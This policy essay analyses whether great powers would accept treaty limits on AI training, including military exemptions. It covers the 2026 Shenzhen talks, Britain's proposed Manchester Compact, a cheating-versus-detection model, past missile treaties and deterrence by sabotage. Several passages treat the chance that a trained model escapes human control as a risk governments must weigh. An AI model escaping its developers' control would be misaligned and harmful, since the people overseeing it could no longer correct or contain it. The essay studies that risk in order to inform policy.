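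On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would not allow regulation to stifle it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". Both versions are discouraging for a treaty on training, but "robust" would rule out strong American laws as well, while "globalist" is aimed at international rules, including any such treaty.

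### China and the Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi also met privately in Shenzhen that day. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a program that picks the target for one drone, but the second probably would not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

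The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), differs again. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but it mentions no agreement about military decisions.

Bessent's version would not limit training. The Chinese army could train the largest model in the world and still comply, as long as an officer approved each attack. Xi's principle is broad enough to cover training, because a developer can lose control of a model before anyone uses it, but it imposes no specific duty.

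China's earlier papers go slightly further. In a position paper submitted to a UN weapons conference in December 2021, China asked countries to keep weapon systems under human control and to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage through AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to the research, development and application of military AI. Development is therefore on China's diplomatic agenda, at least in words, but inspectors can't measure an attitude, and China has proposed no numerical limit. In its account of the talks after the September summit, China again emphasised conduct, saying that the two sides could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

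The United States and China have also turned down weak commitments. Neither endorsed the non-binding declaration that 35 of the 85 countries attending backed at the REAIM summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026.

### Russia and Britain

Russia has been the most consistent opponent of new rules. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". In December 2024 Russia and North Korea cast the only two votes against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. Russian diplomats argue that existing international law is enough.

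Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first three-way summit of their countries. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, the last of which is a promise of dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI. No Russian developer is known to be near the frontier, so a high ceiling on training would barely constrain Russia for now. Russia might still refuse inspections, and others could train models there outside a treaty.

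Britain wants an agreement most openly. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI "is going wrong and step in".
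- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts "can check developers are managing those risks".
- AI is a force for good, "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

The second and third would affect how companies train models, though they set no limit on size. It is unclear from the announcement whether a defence ministry that trains a model counts as a developer. If it does, Britain would be proposing that independent experts check the ministry's work, which no major military power has accepted. Otherwise, the compact would contain an implicit military exemption.

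Burnham may not get even the civilian version. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

### Have the powers discussed only military uses?

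The record mostly supports the view that great powers have discussed limits on particular military uses and not on military training.

| Date | Who | Subject | Military use or training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Military use |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Military use |
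| September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A dialogue and a channel for AI safety | Neither |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Bessent's account | Humans in military decisions | Military use |
| November 2026 | Burnham's proposal | Openness and outside checks for developers | Developers' conduct, with the military unmentioned |

Biden and Xi also spoke in 2024 of developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". So governments do discuss how carefully to develop it, but they don't discuss how much computation to allow.

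Limits on use are easier to accept than limits on training. A president who promises to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons gives up little that generals want and does not have to admit foreign inspectors. Such promises are therefore weak evidence that the same governments would accept a ceiling on training. They do show that Washington and Beijing will discuss their own armed forces' AI at the highest level, even though most AI agreements exclude military matters.

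### Why a government might refuse

A government that gave up a large training run would worry that its rival was doing one in secret. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and might refuse inspectors access to classified research programmes. A country that had trained a forbidden model also couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy.

Only a small number of people can advance the most capable models, which is somewhat reassuring. If several of them stopped publishing and moved to a government site, their colleagues would probably notice. This helps less if AI systems take over much of the research.

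A simpler reason to refuse limits is that the models have military value. Bessent said the lead held by American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. An administration that regards its lead as a defence will see a limit on training as partial disarmament.

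A ceiling also affects the leader and the follower differently. AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept nuclear limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Limits near today's numbers would keep China behind. A common ceiling on training set above what Chinese developers can do now would have the opposite effect, because they could catch up to it while American companies stood still. The United States would then be the more reluctant party. If the ceiling were below existing American models, China might suspect it was meant to preserve the American lead.

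Secrecy adds to the difficulty because chip counts and training data can reveal military plans even when inspectors find no violation. Barnett mentions that, as a last resort at sites where nobody trusts the monitoring, a country could switch off its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. That would prove compliance, but the military could no longer use the models it already has.

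### When cheating pays

Suppose a government is considering a forbidden training run. If nobody finds out, it gains a lead worth V. If someone does, it loses the lead and pays a cost C, for example through sanctions or because its rivals resume their own training. If the probability of detection is p, cheating pays when:

(1 − p)V > pC

A government gains by cheating if p, the chance of being caught, is below V / (V + C), where V is the value of the lead and C is the harm from being caught. If the harm equals the value of the lead, inspectors need at least a 50% chance of catching a cheat. If the harm is four times as large, 20% is enough, and if it is only a quarter as large, they need 80%. Finke expects that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless the treaty let them shut down one another's chips. A government that thinks AI will decide the next war may consider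 damage to its reputation small compared with the lead.

To see what a military exemption does, let V and C both be 100. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a forbidden run, satellites and spies a 20% chance, and a whistleblower a 20% chance. If these are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

p = 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.68

If military sites are closed to inspectors, only intelligence and whistleblowers remain, and p falls to 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36.

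| Arrangement | p | Expected gain, (1 − p)V | Expected loss, pC | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every site open to inspectors | 0.68 | 32 | 68 | No |
| Military sites closed to inspectors, limit still applies | 0.36 | 64 | 36 | Yes |
| No limit on military training | 0 | 100 | 0 | The run is legal |

Even excellent inspections at company data centres would make no difference in the second case, because a government that wanted to cheat would use a military site. In the third case p is 0 because there is no violation to find. Exempting only military use of finished models should leave p close to 0.68, provided inspectors can still confirm that the computers running those models aren't training new ones.

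The probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The model also omits several things that could change the result.

This calculation assumes that a government caught cheating loses its lead, which is true only if someone stops the run in time. If the cheating is discovered after training ends, the government faces the penalty but keeps the model. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever theаdvantage gained (V) is greater than the chance of detection times the penalty (pC). In the example, 100 is greater than 68 even with every site open. Short runs are also harder to catch. If the chance of detection is 5% a month, a four-month run has a 19% chance of discovery, while a two-year programme has a 71% chance.

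The formula also assumes that a government loses nothing by complying while its rival cheats. Suppose instead that it loses 100, and that running its own secret programme would prevent this loss. With every site open, cheating then becomes worthwhile once the government thinks there is more than a 36% chance that its rival is cheating (32 + 36 = 68). Closing military sites makes it harder to dispel that suspicion, so an exemption increases the temptation to cheat for defensive reasons as well as for gain.

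The analysis also leaves out false alarms. A government that expects rivals to accuse it wrongly has less to gain from honesty and may prefer not to sign.

### Why a government might accept

In the formula, the secret model is also purely a benefit to its owner, which is doubtful if the owner might lose control of it. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

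Suppose a country values the lead it would get from a secret model at 100, the model has a 5% chance of escaping control, and an escape would do the country 2,000 in damage. The expected damage is 100, which cancels the value of the lead. The country then gains nothing by cheating, even if nobody can detect it, and a legal exemption for the military is worth nothing to the military. But a defence ministry that puts the chance of escape at 0.5% expects only 10 in damage, which leaves a net gain of 90 and a reason to continue training.

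Much of the disagreement about whether governments would accept limits therefore depends on what their officials come to believe about this risk. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate would regard AI roughly as they regarded nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and such fears helped persuade governments to accept international nuclear inspections. Trump, who told leaders in Shenzhen that AI is "almost completely good", is far from seeing AI this way.

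The other reason to accept a limit is that it restrains the rival. A general who would like a larger model may still prefer that neither side have one, especially if both would have to spend billions to keep up with each other. This reason applies only if the limit covers the rival's army as well as its companies.

### Two missile treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union twice accepted strict limits on important parts of their forces. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 let each country defend only two areas against missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. A country with strong defences might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, while its rival would build more missiles to overcome those defences. Each side therefore gained from the other's restraint.

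The 1972 treaty also banned the development of some systems, such as interceptors based at sea or in space. American officials told the Senate that this ban began at field testing, when the other side could observe the work, and did not cover laboratory research. Models are trained indoors, so in this respect training is more like the laboratory research that negotiators left unrestricted than the field tests they banned.

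Satellites were enough to catch at least one violation. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended because the United States no longer wanted it. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, arguing that the country needed defences against terrorists and hostile states that had not posed a missile threat in 1972, when the treaty was signed. Russia called the decision a mistake. The limits had been fairly easy to accept at first, since the United States shut down its only permitted missile defence site in 1976, within months of completing it.

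The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 went further, banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, more than two thirds of them Soviet. American inspectors kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Great powers can therefore accept foreign inspectors outside their weapons factories when they want an agreement enough.

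In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and complained about American launchers in Romania. The Trump administration withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Its officials also pointed to China, which had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

Each treaty survived for about three decades, longer than a limit on AI would probably need to last before being revised. But both limited weapons that no company sold to civilians, whereas a low ceiling on training would restrict one of the most valuable industries in the world. Countries outside the treaties also helped to end them, and the same could happen to an AI agreement that only two governments sign. Arms control has weakened since then, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear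 arsenals, expired in February 2026.

### Deterrence instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that rivals may restrain each other without a formal agreement. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that saw a rival close to building an AI powerful enough to dominate it would sabotage the project, first through spying and covert interference with training, then through open cyberattacks, and finally, perhaps, by bombing the data centre. Knowing this, neither side would race to build superintelligence.

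A military exemption would not fit this arrangement, because a defence ministry's project would be the most obvious target for attack. For this reason, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn against a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence. They want governments to say in advance what would provoke an attack and to build large data centres away from cities.

Under deterrence, sabotage replaces the treaty's penalty in the cheating formula, and spies have to find the project. If their chance of finding it (p) is 0.36, sabotage would have to do damage worth about 1.8 times the value of the cheating government's lead. With inspectors, p is 0.68, and a penalty of about half the lead's value is enough.

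The threat also gives a government a reason to bury its data centres or scatter its training across many sites, which lowers p further. The trigger, unlike a nuclear attack, is vague. Nobody knows which training run would produce a decisive advantage, so a government might attack too late or bomb an ordinary commercial project. Deterrence plausibly describes what might happen if talks fail, but it seems dangerous as a substitute for them, although governments that feared sabotage might find inspections more attractive.

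### Civilian rules first, or limits in stages

Governments could regulate civilian AI first and leave military AI for later, as Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 and as the Manchester Compact may do in practice. This would keep inspectors out of military sites, but the rules might be hard to extend to armed forces. If defence ministries respond by training their own models, more people and equipment will depend on the exemption each year, making it harder to remove.

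Governments could also raise or lower the limits in stages. Finke recommends an agreement with a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for continuing AI development safely. The limit would then rise in steps as countries met those conditions. None of the existing treaties he surveyed included a condition for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. A fixed period might reassure a defence ministry that it wasn't giving up large models permanently. But if everyone expected the agreement to lapse, laboratories could spend the period preparing to race when it ended.

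Coverage could also expand in stages. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, without limiting the number of launches. Washington and Beijing might similarly announce any training run above 10^27 FLOP, including military ones, through the safety channel they agreed on in September, without having to show their data or explain the run's purpose. Notices alone wouldn't prevent any training, but unlike an exemption, they would establish that military training is a proper subject for the agreement. Barnett considers a refusal to accept international verification reversible, but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Slow stages are therefore reasonable only if such a model is still some way off.

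### Amodei's plan and government projects

In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed American legislation that would require frontier laboratories to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. It would also let the government block risky training and make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

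Unlike most proposals that powerful people have made in 2026, the plan is about training. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed his earlier call for a slowdown in September. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November version as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

The duties fall on frontier laboratories, and the government enforces them. Because the duties would cover a commercial base model that the Pentagon also uses, the military might wait longer for its next version. A model that the Pentagon trained itself would not automatically be covered, and a regulator would find it as hard to block as it would under the bills already before Congress.

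An American law also can't bind the Chinese army. Congress could make the waiting period depend on China adopting a similar one, but officials in each country would then want to know whether the other country's rule covered military laboratories.
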